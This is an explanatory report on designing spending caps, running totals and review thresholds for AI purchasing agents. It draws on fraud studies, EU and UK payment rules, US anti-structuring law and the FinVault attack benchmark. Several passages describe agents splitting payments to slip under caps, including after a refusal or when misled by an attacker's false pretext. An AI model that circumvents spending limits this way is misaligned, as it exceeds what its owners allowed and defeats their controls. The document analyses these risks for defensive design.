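Much depends on C, which is hard to measure. *Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction* (Wedge, Kanter and colleagues, 2017) tested fraud models on records from the Spanish bank BBVA. It cites a 2015 industry report that put wrongly blocked sales at $118 billion and actual card fraud at $9 billion. In the same report, 32% of shoppers whose cards were declined stopped buying from that merchant. The two totals aren't directly comparable, because a blocked sale costs the merchant its profit rather than the full price, and many customers pay another way.

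Wedge and colleagues trained a new model on each card's past behavior and compared it with the bank's existing system on 1.85 million payments. They tried two thresholds for the new model, one on the probability of fraud and one on that probability multiplied by the size of the payment.

| | Existing system | New model, by probability | New model, by probability × amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| False declines | 289,124 | 53,592 | 133,254 |
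| Missed frauds | 4,741 | 5,247 | 4,729 |
| Cost of false declines | €319,422 | €39,342 | €183,503 |
| Cost of missed frauds | €125,138 | €638,941 | €71,564 |
| Total cost | €444,560 | €678,283 | €255,066 |

The version with the fewest false declines had the highest total cost because it missed more of the large frauds. Weighting by amount more than doubled its false declines but cut the total cost by over 60%. This is good evidence for considering the amount, as the cost rule does.

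However, this ranking depends on a low estimate of the cost of a false decline. Wedge and colleagues counted only the bank's lost fees, at 1.75% of half the declined sales, or about €1.10 per decline under the existing system. If each false decline cost more than about €7, the version that ignored amounts would have been the cheaper of the two new versions. At €20 per false decline, it would have cost €1.7 million and the other €2.7 million.

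The test also used only cards that had fraud on them at some point. About 1 in 43 payments in that sample was fraudulent, compared with about 1 in 8,000 in the bank's full records. In the test, 88% of the payments that the existing system flagged were legitimate, and the share would probably be higher in ordinary traffic.

Thresholds also go out of date as fraudsters change their methods. In *ARMS*, Aparício, Barata and colleagues (2020) built software that searches for the best combination of fraud rules, and tested it on six months of data from two online merchants. At one, it turned off about half of 193 rules and kept 95% of the original recall. At the other, it turned off about 80% of the rules without raising the false-positive rate. Many of the rules were adding little. The researchers tested whole sets of rules because switching one off can change the effect of another.

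Aparício and colleagues also describe an earlier system by Duman and co-workers, with reported savings of 212% but a 67% rise in false positives. After tuning it manually, the developers settled for savings of 189% and a 35% rise in false positives.

One of the two merchants in *ARMS* automatically declined about 14 times as many payments as it had confirmed frauds. Nobody finds out whether a declined payment was legitimate, so a firm that treats all its past declines as fraud will repeat its mistakes. A firm can reduce this problem by testing a rule in what Lithic calls shadow mode before enforcing it, and recording which payments the rule would have stopped.

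### Why thresholds learned from people misfit agents

A payment count limit that suits people can be far too low for an agent. If 99% of cardholders make at most ten purchases a day, a daily limit of ten may be sensible for people. A purchasing agent that restocks an office every Monday might place 40 orders in 20 minutes, so it would hit that limit every week even when it is working correctly.

A token bucket fits this pattern better than a daily limit. The firm can set the bucket's size from the largest normal burst and its refill rate from average spending. Say Monday's orders come to $1,800 and the rest of the week's to $400. A $2,000 bucket refilled at $2,500 a week allows all of these orders and caps spending in any seven days at $4,500. A daily limit of $2,000 would allow $14,000 over the same period.

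A limit on value can be far too loose when payments are small. Agents buying online services made a median payment of $0.007 in the payment records behind *Agentic Commerce Bench*. At that size, an agent could make about 71,000 payments before it reached a $500 daily limit. Payments this small rarely go through cards, because of fixed fees. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) gives the example of a flat $0.30 card fee, which would take nearly all of a $0.31 payment. Agents can instead make small payments through x402, which settles each purchase in digital dollars on a blockchain.

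Fraud teams also treat automation, high frequency and identical amounts as signs of a bot. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a study of 136.7 million x402 payments, explains that legitimate agents show all of these signs because they are bots.

The time of day is more informative. Ling and colleagues measured how much each payer's activity rose and fell over 24 hours, with zero meaning a constant rate. Payers of publicly advertised services had a median score of 0.79, which suggests that many of their agents were working for people and followed those people's daily schedules. Payers in groups of linked wallets scored 0.12 or less. A rule against payments at night would therefore interrupt some agents much more than others. About 85% of payments stayed within a single wallet or group of linked wallets, so a percentile taken from the raw traffic would mostly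 reflect operators moving their own money.

The agent's own history is a better baseline. Srivastava and Paul set each simulated agent's limit at 2.5 to 12 times its typical spending. Their detectors flagged 90% of sessions with an over-limit payment, but only 11% of sessions that broke a velocity rule. They also flagged 6.5% of clean sessions. The 11% figure is imprecise because it comes from just 37 sessions. A new agent has no history, and a patient attacker can shift the baseline gradually or split payments to stay under the limit.

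A hijacked agent may also keep to its usual pattern. *Securing Agentic Commerce Through Behavior-Aware Fraud Detection and Cybersecurity* (2026) tested a fraud detector on simulated payments. Adding behavioral data raised the detector's F1 score (which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1) from 0.52 to 0.67. Data specific to agents raised it only to 0.69. The full system rejected every payment outside an agent's permitted scope but approved 27% of the payments from compromised agents.

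Escalating a very small payment for review can also cost more than the payment is worth. If a review costs $1, checking a $0.007 payment costs 143 times its value. Srivastava and Paul calculated that running their detectors on the test traffic would cost $138, mostly for reviews, to protect $18 of payments. The cost of detection equaled the value protected when the median payment was about $0.05, and was about a fifth of that value when the median was $5. A firm whose agent buys office supplies can therefore afford to have someone check individual payments. For agents that pay fractions of a cent, Srivastava and Paul suggest that a person review the agent as a whole once enough evidence has built up against it.

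## European and UK payment rules that tie the cap to the fraud rate

Card issuers choose most velocity limits themselves, but European law sets some caps for them. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) covers banks and other payment providers. Under it, the largest online payment that a provider may let through without a security check depends on the provider's recent fraud rate.

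A provider normally has to put an electronic payment through strong customer authentication, which requires at least two kinds of proof that the payer is genuine. In *Contactless Payment Limits* (2025), the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a UK regulator, lists three kinds: something the customer knows, such as a PIN; something only the customer has, such as a card or phone; and a physical trait, such as a fingerprint. These checks slow payments down, so the regulation exempts some low-risk payments. A customer can still exceed an exemption's cap by authenticating the payment, so the caps work like the escalation thresholds that a firm might set for an agent.

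### Caps on small payments

Two of the exemptions cover small payments, and each has a per-payment cap, a cumulative cap and a count.

| | Contactless payment in a shop | Low-value online payment |
|---|---|---|
| Most per payment | €50 | €30 |
| Most in total since the customer last authenticated | €150 | €100 |
| Most payments in a row since the customer last authenticated | 5 | 5 |

A provider must apply the per-payment cap but can choose between the total and the count, and that choice affects how much a thief can take with a stolen contactless card and no PIN. Under the count, a thief could make five payments of €50, for €250. The total is tighter, but it applies to "previous" payments, so on a literal reading a fourth €50 payment would pass after three had brought the total to exactly €150. Software that adds the new payment before checking the total against the limit would hold the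 thief to €150 instead of €200.

Both counters restart only when the customer authenticates, so a thief without the PIN gets one allowance, not a new one each day. A firm could treat an agent the same way and renew its allowance only after a person has reviewed its recent purchases. This would limit the possible loss over a long weekend to one allowance, instead of one per day under a daily limit. However, an agent that used up its allowance on Saturday would have to wait until someone returned to work.

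Some exemptions depend on the payee instead of the amount. A provider can skip authentication when the payee is on the customer's list of trusted payees, or when the payment belongs to a series with the same amount and payee. The customer has to authenticate to change the list or start the series. A company could similarly let a purchasing agent pay approved suppliers freely but require a person to approve any new one. Companies that pay through dedicated corporate systems can also be exempt, if regulators are satisfied that those systems are at least as secure.

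### The fraud-rate ladder

For larger online payments, a provider can use an exemption called transaction risk analysis. Articles 18 and 19 of the regulation set out how it works:

1. The provider adds up the value of its fraudulent remote payments over 90 days, including any money it later recovered. It does this separately for card payments and credit transfers.
2. It divides that sum by the value of all its remote payments of the same type. The result is its fraud rate.
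3. It compares the fraud rate with a table of reference rates to find the highest cap it may use.
4. It checks each payment up to that cap in real time for warning signs, such as unusual spending, malware, a known fraud pattern or an abnormal location.
5. If it finds none, it may skip authentication.

The reference rates are in the Annex to *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389*. The table below also multiplies each rate by its cap.

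| Cap without authentication | Highest fraud rate, cards | Cap × rate, cards | Highest fraud rate, transfers | Cap × rate, transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | €0.13 | 0.015% | €0.015 |
| €250 | 0.06% | €0.15 | 0.01% | €0.025 |
| €500 | 0.01% | €0.05 | 0.005% | €0.025 |

No provider can use this exemption for payments above €500, however low its fraud rate. A provider whose card fraud rate is above 0.13% can't use it for card payments at all, but can still use the €30 exemption.

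Multiplying each cap by its reference fraud rate gives the average loss per payment if every payment were exactly at the cap and fraud ran at that rate. For cards, this loss is about the same at €100 and €250, then falls by two-thirds at €500. Keeping it at 13 cents would allow a fraud rate of 0.026% at the €500 cap, more than twice the actual limit of 0.01%.

These losses are only illustrative, because the fraud rate covers remote payments of every size, including those that customers authenticated. In reply to a question, *Calculation of fraud rates in relation to Exemption Threshold Values (ETVs)*, the European Banking Authority (EBA) said that a provider cannot calculate a separate rate for each band of payment values. A provider with a card fraud rate of 0.10% can therefore exempt card payments only up to €100, even if it sees almost no fraud between €100 and €250. The questioner had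 pointed out that this reading would make the higher caps much harder to reach.

An overall fraud rate can also hide a high rate among exempt payments. Suppose a provider handles €90 million of authenticated payments with a fraud rate of 0.03%, and €10 million of exempt payments with a rate of 0.30%. Its overall rate is 0.057%, which qualifies for the €250 cap, although the rate on exempt payments is five times the reference rate. Regulators can detect this because providers have to record fraud separately for each exemption. An agent's owner would need a similar breakdown. Otherwise, good results on thousands of routine orders that a person approved could lead the owner to give the agent more freedom on orders that nobody checks.

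### When the fraud rate rises

Under Article 20, a provider whose fraud rate goes above the reference rate for its cap has to tell its regulator immediately and explain how it plans to bring the rate down. It can keep using the cap unless the rate stays too high for two consecutive quarters, when it has to drop to the highest cap it still qualifies for. For example, a provider with card fraud of 0.08% would drop from €250 to €100. It can return to the higher cap after one quarter at or below the reference rate, once it has notified the regulator and supplied evidence.

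The cap falls automatically, but only after a delay. Suppose a provider handles €100 million of remote card payments a quarter, and its fraud rate jumps from 0.05% to 0.12%. By the time it has to lower its cap, it has had €140,000 of extra fraud. Tying the cap to the fraud rate therefore does little against a sudden attack, which the provider has to contain with its real-time checks and the cap on each payment.

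The rules also lower a cap only after two bad quarters but let it rise again after one good quarter. That may suit a bank, because one unlucky quarter would otherwise mean extra checks for all its customers. An agent's owner would usually want the reverse, because lowering the agent's cap by mistake means a few weeks of extra reviews, while a faulty agent that keeps its higher cap for six months could do far more harm.

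An agent's owner couldn't copy the reference rates either, because they only work for large payment volumes. At a rate of 0.01%, one €500 fraud uses up the allowance for €5 million of payments. An agent that spends €10,000 a quarter would have a fraud rate of zero until its first bad payment, so it would qualify for the top cap from the start. A single bad payment of €20 would then raise its rate to 0.2%, which is above every reference rate.

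The owner would also have to decide what counts as a loss. The regulation counts only unauthorized and fraudulent payments, but many of an agent's losses come from its own mistakes, such as duplicate orders. The regulation also counts losses before any recovery, which makes sense for agents too, because a mistaken order is evidence of a fault even if the seller takes the goods back.

### The end of the UK's contactless cap

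The UK kept these rules after it left the EU, but changed the amounts. The cap on a single contactless payment was £10 in 2007 and rose in steps to £45 in 2020 and £100 in 2021, according to a history by Which?, a consumer group. From 2021, a provider also had to ask for authentication after £300 of contactless payments or after five in a row.

In March 2025 the FCA asked for views on several alternatives. One would extend the ladder to shops, letting a provider set higher contactless caps as long as its fraud stayed below published reference rates. Another would raise the cap to £200 or more, perhaps with a cumulative cap of £2,000. The FCA also considered leaving the rules alone.

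Both of the first two ideas drew objections from the industry. EMA (2025) objected that reference rates could put smaller providers at a disadvantage, since large institutions can spend more on staying below them. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, thought £100 was still appropriate because most payments were far smaller. It expected a higher cap to bring little economic benefit, increase fraud and make cards more attractive to steal.

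Contactless fraud was low at the time, at about 1.3p per £100 spent (0.013%), according to the FCA's *Proposed contactless changes could increase convenience for consumers* (2025). Under the EU's tiers for online card payments, that rate would allow a cap of €250 but is slightly too high for €500. But providers achieved that rate with a £100 cap and regular PIN checks, and a higher cap could attract more theft. Card lenders face the same difficulty when they estimate defaults at higher limits.

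Payment Expert's *Not even the sky is the (contactless) limit* (2025) reports the FCA's estimate of how caps of £150 per payment and £450 in total would affect fraud. If providers and criminals behaved as they had in 2021, fraud could rise by up to £31.3 million a year over three years. The FCA called this a worst case, partly because more people now pay with phone wallets, which authenticate the customer on the phone. Payment Expert also gives the increase as 131% of the current fraud rate, but £31.3 million is only about 75% of the £41.5 million of contactless fraud in 2023, so the percentage must have a different base.

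That scenario raised both caps together, so it can't show which matters more. In a later opinion piece, Payment Expert (2026) argued that the cumulative checks had always protected customers more than the £100 cap. Arithmetic supports this for a stolen card. Under a £300 total, a thief without the PIN can take about £300 whether the per-payment cap is £100 or £150, and the higher cap only reduces the number of payments needed. Raising the total would increase the loss.

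The FCA announced its decision in *Handbook Notice No 136* (2025). Of the 155 public responses to its formal proposal, 84% were opposed, mostly out of concern about fraud. The FCA replied that most objectors assumed providers would raise their caps, which it thought unlikely in the short term. Neither objectors nor supporters sent data on costs or benefits, and the FCA did not estimate them because it expected most caps to stay where they were.

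The £100 cap and the £300 or five-payment check stopped being mandatory on 19 March 2026. A provider can now skip authentication for any contactless payment that it reasonably identifies as low risk. It may still use fixed caps to do this, and the FCA's guidance recommends them as a clear method that customers easily understand. Low-value online payments still have a £25 cap and a limit of either £85 in total or five payments.

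The FCA did not adopt reference rates for contactless payments. In its guidance, it warns only that a "significant increase" in fraud could mean that a provider is exempting payments it shouldn't. The FCA plans to use fraud data to decide which providers to look at first. This gives providers more freedom than reference rates would, but they can't work out in advance what fraud rate would lose them the exemption.

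Shortly before the change, Which? asked 13 card providers about the £100 cap, and none had immediate plans to raise or remove it. Retail Systems' *Contactless card limits scrapped* reports that Revolut is also keeping it. The average contactless payment is just under £18, so few customers would notice a higher cap. Many shops' card terminals decline contactless payments above £100, so shops would also have to update them.

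Most large banks already let customers set a lower cap, and the FCA now encourages all providers to consider this. According to the industry, fewer than 1% of customers who can change their cap do. A firm that lets each department adjust its agent's cap should probably expect few to do so, which makes the starting value important.

### The EU's replacement law

The EU is replacing the law behind its own caps with a new payments regulation and directive. The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, adopted both on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to 0 (Berryman, 2026, *Two EU sites, two clocks*). In early November, the European Parliament still had to give them a second reading. After publication, the regulation will take effect in stages over 18 to 21 months, according to *Ue*, a report by the news agency Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor. If the EU publishes it in early 2027, the first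 provisions would apply from the second half of 2028. The 2018 rules remain in force for now.

The new regulation also strengthens the requirements for monitoring payments and links a provider's failure to monitor to customer refunds, according to a legal summary on Mondaq.

### A published schedule, with the firm liable

The EU publishes a schedule that sets a payment provider's cap according to its fraud rate. A card lender also raises limits as a borrower's record improves, but it decides when and by how much. A payment provider can look up the cap for any fraud rate, which gives it a clear reason to reduce fraud. It also can't argue for an exception after a bad quarter. A firm could write a similar schedule for its agents before they start work, when nobody is yet pressing for a particular agent to have a higher cap.

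A schedule sets only the highest cap a provider may use. Providers also have a reason to set a lower one, because they pay for most of the fraud. UK providers generally have to refund unauthorized payments. They can make a customer bear the first £35, but Which? finds that they rarely do. The FCA relied on this liability when it gave up the fixed caps, and the banks' behavior so far is consistent with its reasoning. An unnamed source told Computer Weekly that a bank's choice of limit depends on how well it detects misuse and on who is liable.

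Inside a firm, the department that wants a higher cap for its agent may not be the one that pays for the agent's losses. For example, a higher cap might save a purchasing department $300 a month in reviews while adding $500 a month to the firm's expected loss. The department gains $300 a month if the losses come out of a central budget, but can expect to lose $200 a month if they come out of its own. Charging losses to the department removes the incentive to ask for too much, but only for losses the department can afford. A department with $50,000 left in its budget can't cover a $200,000 mistake, so the firm still needs a fixed maximum that stays the same however well the agent performs.

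## Splitting payments to stay under a threshold

An agent can easily get around a fixed maximum on each payment if it can divide a large payment into smaller ones. The best-documented case is splitting cash deposits and withdrawals to avoid the reports that US banks have to file on large ones. American law calls this structuring.

### Cash deposits under $10,000

In 1970 Congress passed a law that requires banks to report cash transactions above $10,000. The reports may help criminal or tax investigations, but the threshold doesn't block any transactions. By the mid-1980s criminals were splitting large sums to avoid the reports, according to *Searching for Smurfs* (Jensen, Ferwerda and Wewer, 2025). Someone with $27,000 in cash, for example, could make three deposits of $9,000. "Smurfs" is slang for the helpers who make such deposits.

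Several federal appeals courts did not consider splitting payments to stay under a reporting threshold a crime, according to *Structuring*, a page in the U.S. Department of Justice's manual for prosecutors. Congress made it one in October 1986. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* sets a maximum sentence of five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases, such as a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year.

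The offence depends on the depositor's purpose. A shop owner who deposits $9,000 every Friday because that is all the cash in the till commits no crime, but one who holds back $2,000 to avoid a report does. In 1994 the Supreme Court ruled in *Ratzlaf v. United States* that prosecutors also had to prove the defendant knew structuring was illegal. Prosecutors had to drop many pending cases, and Congress removed that requirement later that year.

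Banks have a separate duty to add up related transactions, whatever the customer's purpose. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Aggregation* rule, a bank must treat several cash transactions across its US branches as one if it knows that they are by or on behalf of the same person and they total more than $10,000 in one business day. The Treasury wrote this duty into its regulations in 1987, according to a notice on the site of FINRA, which oversees US brokers. Before that, it was only an instruction on the reporting form.

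Three $9,000 deposits on one day would therefore trigger a report, but the same deposits on three different days would not. Deposits spread over several days can still be the crime of structuring, which FinCEN (2025), the Treasury's financial crimes bureau, defines as covering any amount of cash, at one or more institutions, on one or more days. A bank that suspects structuring must file a separate suspicious activity report if the transactions total at least $5,000.

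The aggregation rule also treats weekend and holiday deposits as if they were made on the next business day. If a firm counted an agent's spending this way, the agent's daily limit would not renew over a long weekend while nobody is checking.

### Finding splitting in payment data

Splitting leaves too many payments just below a threshold and too few just above it, a pattern economists call bunching. An analyst can detect it by estimating how many payments of each size there would be without the threshold, then comparing those estimates with the actual counts.

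Suppose a firm has a person review purchases of $500 or more. Based on its purchases of other sizes, it expects 100 purchases just below $500 and 80 just above, but it finds 140 below and 60 above. If an agent had split 20 purchases in two, the firm would see these 40 extra purchases below the threshold and 20 missing above it.

Jensen and colleagues used this idea to test whether money launderers know a bank's secret thresholds. Besides following public reporting rules, banks set confidential thresholds for flagging transactions to their own staff, and an employee could leak them. The test has four steps:

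1. Sort the transactions into bands by the logarithm of their size, with the threshold on the boundary between two bands.
2. Fit a smooth curve, a high-degree polynomial, to the bands away from the threshold, and use it to predict the share of transactions in the bands near it.
3. Add the excess below the threshold to the shortfall above it.
4. Repeat the calculation on 10,000 random resamples of the data, and take the 5th percentile of the results as a lower limit. A lower limit above zero is evidence of splitting.

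If n_i is the actual share of transactions in band i and m_i is the predicted share, the third step calculates

ζ = Σ (n_i − m_i) over the bands just below + Σ (m_i − n_i) over the bands just above.

In the firm's example, if it made 5,000 purchases in all, ζ is (40 + 20) / 5,000, or 1.2%.

The researchers applied the test to 2019 transactions at Spar Nord, a Danish bank with about 440,000 clients. They kept the two transaction types confidential, calling them A (about 50,000 transactions) and B (about 250,000). They also simulated data with similar characteristics and split some of the transactions. The table gives ζ for one band on each side of the threshold, with the lower limit in brackets.

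| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, no splitting | −0.06% (−0.32%) | −0.02% (−0.17%) |
| Simulated, 0.1% of transactions split | 0.19% (−0.06%) | 0.26% (0.12%) |
| Simulated, 0.5% of transactions split | 1.20% (0.90%) | 1.25% (1.08%) |
| Real transactions | −0.97% (−1.25%) | 0.12% (−0.01%) |

The test found no evidence of splitting in the real data, and therefore no evidence that the thresholds had leaked. Type B came close to showing splitting in this version, but its estimates were negative when the researchers included more bands above the threshold. The bank later dropped the type A threshold, which allowed a second check. Transaction sizes in the month before the change did not differ detectably from those in the same period a year later (p = 0.26). Comparisons over more than two months showed a difference, which Jensen and colleagues attribute to Denmark's Covid-19 lockdown.

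The simulations probably overstate the test's sensitivity. They placed every split piece in the one band below the threshold that the test examines, and pieces too small to fall in that band would be harder to detect. The curve also fit the real type A data poorly. With two bands above the threshold, the estimate from the real data was −3.22%. Splitting 0.5% of the simulated transactions raised the estimate by about 1.5 points, and the same rise in the real data would still leave the estimate well below zero.

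This test is also hard to use on a single agent, whose log is usually far too short. Sellers often choose prices such as $499, which produce a cluster below $500 without any splitting. Comparing purchases from before and after the cap took effect would help distinguish that cluster from splitting. If the cap blocks payments, the firm also has to log refused requests, because no completed payment will be above the cap.

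### How much a limit allows

An agent with a per-action cap c can still spend a larger amount A by splitting it into A/c payments, rounded up. With a $500 cap, it can make a $10,000 purchase in 20 payments. Splitting is more work for people, because each extra cash deposit takes another trip or another helper. An agent can make 20 payments almost as easily as one, so a per-action cap does little to deter it from splitting.

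A limit on total spending works better. If an agent can spend at most W in each period, and someone detects the problem after N periods, then

loss ≤ W × N.

N counts any partly used period at the start or end. If k agents each have their own limit W, the bound becomes k × W × N. A firm that can tolerate losing T should set W no higher than T / (kN).

For example, a firm that can tolerate a $14,000 loss and checks its agent's purchases every seven days can allow $2,000 a day. If it runs four agents, it can give each a separate limit of $500 a day or have all four share one $2,000 limit. If the firm checks every four days instead, the total can rise to $3,500 a day for the same possible loss. More frequent checks therefore let the agents spend more each day, but they take more of a reviewer's time.

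But a reviewer may miss the splitting because each small payment looks normal. If each weekly check has an even chance of catching it, detection takes two weeks on average, and the firm can lose $28,000 in that time. There is a one-in-eight chance that three checks in a row miss it, in which case the firm could lose more than $42,000.

### Whose payments to add up

A total only limits splitting if it includes all the pieces. Say a firm wants a person to approve any spending above $2,000 a day, and its agents make these five payments for one trade fair on the same day:

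| Agent | Department | Payee | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Marketing | Printer | $900 |
| 1 | Marketing | Caterer | $900 |
| 2 | Marketing | Caterer | $900 |
| 3 | Sales | Printer | $900 |
| 3 | Sales | Hotel | $900 |

The largest total for any agent or payee is $1,800, so a limit per agent or per payee would allow every payment. Marketing's total is $2,700, so a limit per department would stop one of its payments. Only a total for the trade fair or the whole firm would show that the firm was spending $4,500.

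Broader totals catch more splitting but also count unrelated purchases together. If ten departments each buy $300 of stationery from the same large online seller, a $2,000 limit per payee would interrupt the seventh department's purchase, even though nobody had split a payment.

American cash-reporting rules group payments in several ways. Banks add up each person's cash for the day, including deposits that others make for them. FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses with Common Ownership* (2012) explains how banks should add up cash from companies with the same owner. Shops and other businesses that receive cash have to consider what it is for, because the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) requires them to report multiple payments for a single transaction or for "two or more related transactions".

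Grouping by purpose matches what a firm usually wants to control, but someone has to decide which payments are related. If the agent labels its own purchases, it can put parts of the same project under different headings, even by mistake. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in an invented insurance case. Company policy is to escalate an application to a senior person if it has three or more significant exceptions. The application starts with four, but software steps merge or dismiss three of them, each for a defensible reason. The final check counts one exception and doesn't escalate the case. The paper recommends recalculating such counts from the original records instead of the processed version. For purchases, the firm could group payments by the original staff request, using a reference number that the agent can't change.

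### Splitting by agents

An agent can exceed a spending limit through several small purchases without intending to evade it. Kurady and colleagues give the example of an office-supplies agent that needs approval for any purchase above $100 and may spend no more than $250 a day. It makes three purchases of $90 in one day. Each passes the $100 check, but they total $270. The firm has a written daily limit, but no software adds up the purchases. Kurady and colleagues call this a cumulative sum violation. The firm has to add a check on the total, because even a more accurate check on individual purchases would let all three through.

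Software can also check the total too early. Suppose an insurer's policy requires a manager to review any applicant with more than $250,000 of losses in the past five years. The first document shows $210,000, so the application passes. A later document adds $75,000, bringing the total to $285,000, but the software doesn't repeat the check. The insurer already has the right rule and only needs to apply it again to the final figure. A purchasing agent could cause the same problem if the firm checks an order at $480 and the seller then adds $60 for delivery. Checking the total again just before payment would catch this.

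Both examples are illustrations, so they don't show how often agents break limits this way. But an agent can break a limit through ordinary purchases if a check is missing or runs too early. An agent trying to be helpful might also split an order on purpose. If software rejects its order for 30 chairs, the agent may order 15 twice to fill the request.

American law considers purpose because it has to decide whether a person deserves punishment. A firm that only wants to limit its losses doesn't need to know why an agent split a payment, because the total is the same whether the agent made a mistake, followed an attacker's instructions or bought three unrelated things. The reason matters afterwards, when the firm decides whether to fix the agent, investigate an attack or raise the limit.

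*FinVault* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents under deliberate attack in 31 simulated financial workplaces, where the agents could change records and move money. In one, an agent reviews international transfers and must refuse requests to split a large transfer to avoid reporting rules. When an attacker gave a false pretext for splitting a transfer, the agent did it. The paper reports that this attack worked every time, but this was a case study of one attack, so it does not mean that agents agree to every splitting request.

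The benchmark's 856 attacks succeeded 6.7% of the time against the most resistant of ten models and 50% of the time against the least resistant. Yang and colleagues tested models from 2025 and earlier, and newer ones may resist more of the attacks. Even the most resistant model failed too often for a bank to rely on the agent's judgment alone.

The researchers also tested three guard models, which screen requests for signs of an attack.

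| Guard model | Attacks flagged | Legitimate requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard 4 | 61.1% | 29.9% |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 37.4% | 43.9% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 22.1% | 12.2% |

LLaMA Guard 3 flagged legitimate requests more often than attacks. LLaMA Guard 4 did better, but if 1 in 100 requests were an attack, only about 2% of the requests it flagged would be attacks. A running total for each customer would catch splitting more reliably, because it would add up the split payments no matter what the attacker had told the agent.

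### Defences and their costs

Running totals are the most direct defence, and a firm can keep them over several periods at once. With a limit of $2,000 a day and $5,000 a month, an agent spending $1,900 a day would reach the monthly limit on its third day. But legitimate purchases use up the monthly allowance too, so a busy month may bring more escalations. Kurady and colleagues also note that keeping full records and recalculating totals takes storage and delays decisions. The totals will be wrong if the same supplier appears under two names.

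Keeping a threshold secret makes it harder to split payments to stay under it. US banks generally set their confidential thresholds below the public $10,000 threshold. But Jensen and colleagues cite several cases of bank employees helping criminals launder money, so a bank can't assume that its thresholds stay secret. An agent also learns something about a hidden threshold whenever software refuses a payment. And an honest agent that doesn't know its limit can't plan around it, so it will have more requests refused.

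A firm can instead have software pick a random review threshold between $300 and $500 for each payment, which gives a $400 payment a 50% chance of review. Someone splitting $10,000 into 25 such payments would almost certainly face at least one review, but staff would also have to review half of all legitimate $400 purchases. Reviewing a random 5% of payments, whatever their size, takes less staff time, and splitting a purchase into 20 payments raises the chance of at least one review from 5% to 64%. The reviewer also has to see the related payments, because a single $500 piece may look normal.

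Thresholds can also vary by place. The U.S. Code lets the Treasury order extra reporting in a particular area. Blankenship (2026) reports in *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions* that certain money services businesses in Texas and New Mexico now have to report cash transactions of $1,000 or more. A firm could similarly lower its review threshold for a new supplier or a type of purchase that has caused problems.

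Reviewing clusters of payments just below a threshold can reveal splitting that the totals miss, but such a cluster is weak evidence of wrongdoing. FinCEN tells banks that transactions near $10,000 are not enough by themselves to require a suspicious activity report.

Acting on the pattern alone can harm innocent people. Welling (1989), in *Smurfs, Money Laundering and the Federal Criminal Law*, judged that the harm from money laundering and the drug trade justified the structuring law's intrusion on privacy. But TIGTA, a Treasury watchdog, found in *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017) that tax investigators had used the law mainly against people with legal income. In its sample, the money was legal in 91% of the 278 investigations where it could determine the source, according to Accounting Today's *IRS seized funds from lawful activity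 when pursuing anti-structuring cases*. Some of these people may still have split deposits to avoid reports, which is illegal even with legal money, but the figure suggests that the pattern is a poor guide to serious crime. A cluster of an agent's purchases below the cap is therefore a good reason to review them together, but not enough on its own to shut the agent down.

Lowering a threshold forces anyone splitting a payment to use more pieces, but it also creates more reports to read. In a letter summarized by the law firm Orrick (2026), US lawmakers said that about 21.5 million cash reports were filed in 2025, and cited a 2024 government finding that law enforcement had accessed only 5.4% of such reports. Banks have to prepare all of them, though unread reports may still deter some criminals.

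The $10,000 threshold has not changed since 1970, so because of inflation it now covers transactions of lower real value. A Senate bill would raise it to $30,000 and adjust it for inflation every five years (ABA Banking Journal's *Senators propose raising BSA reporting thresholds* (2025)). In September 2026 the Treasury was also considering higher thresholds and rules that take into account how long a bank has known a customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). An agent's cap can become outdated in the same way. After ten years of 3% inflation, $500 would buy only what $372 buys today, so under a $500 cap more routine orders would need approval and the agent would have more occasions to split them.

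## Order limits in automated trading: Knight Capital and Citigroup

A very large order can move a share's price, so stockbrokers' software routinely divides it into many small ones and sends them to exchanges. Brokers call the original the parent order and the pieces child orders. Each child order commits the firm's money, and the software sends them far faster than a person could review them. Brokers therefore had to set limits on autonomous programs long before AI agents could spend money. Two of the brokers' most expensive failures are unusually well documented because regulators investigated them and published the details.

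### What a US broker must check before sending an order

In November 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, for brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange. The rule's text, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires a broker to set in advance a total credit threshold for each customer and a total capital threshold for its own trading, and to reject any order that would exceed the relevant threshold. The broker must also reject apparent duplicates and orders that break suitable limits on price or size, either singly or over a short period. It must keep direct control of these checks and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply with the rule.

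The rule contains no dollar amounts. SEC staff call the choice of threshold a matter of "reasonable business judgment" (*Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls*, 2014). They expect a broker to consider the customer's business, finances and trading patterns, and to record its decision. The broker should be able to show why it chose the number, how the number meaningfully limits its exposure, and how it checks that the number is still appropriate. It may raise a threshold that has just blocked an order, but it must follow its own procedures and record the reason.

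Brokers asked whether they could instead let an order through and cancel it immediately. The SEC staff said no, because the exchange might fill the order first. An owner who relies on reversing an agent's bad payments takes a similar risk.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares in 2011 and 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how one faulty software update cost the firm more than $460 million.

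The New York Stock Exchange was about to start a program for small investors' orders, so Knight wrote new code for SMARS, its order-splitting system. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted, and it reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven of the system's eight servers but missed the last one. Knight did not require a second person to check.

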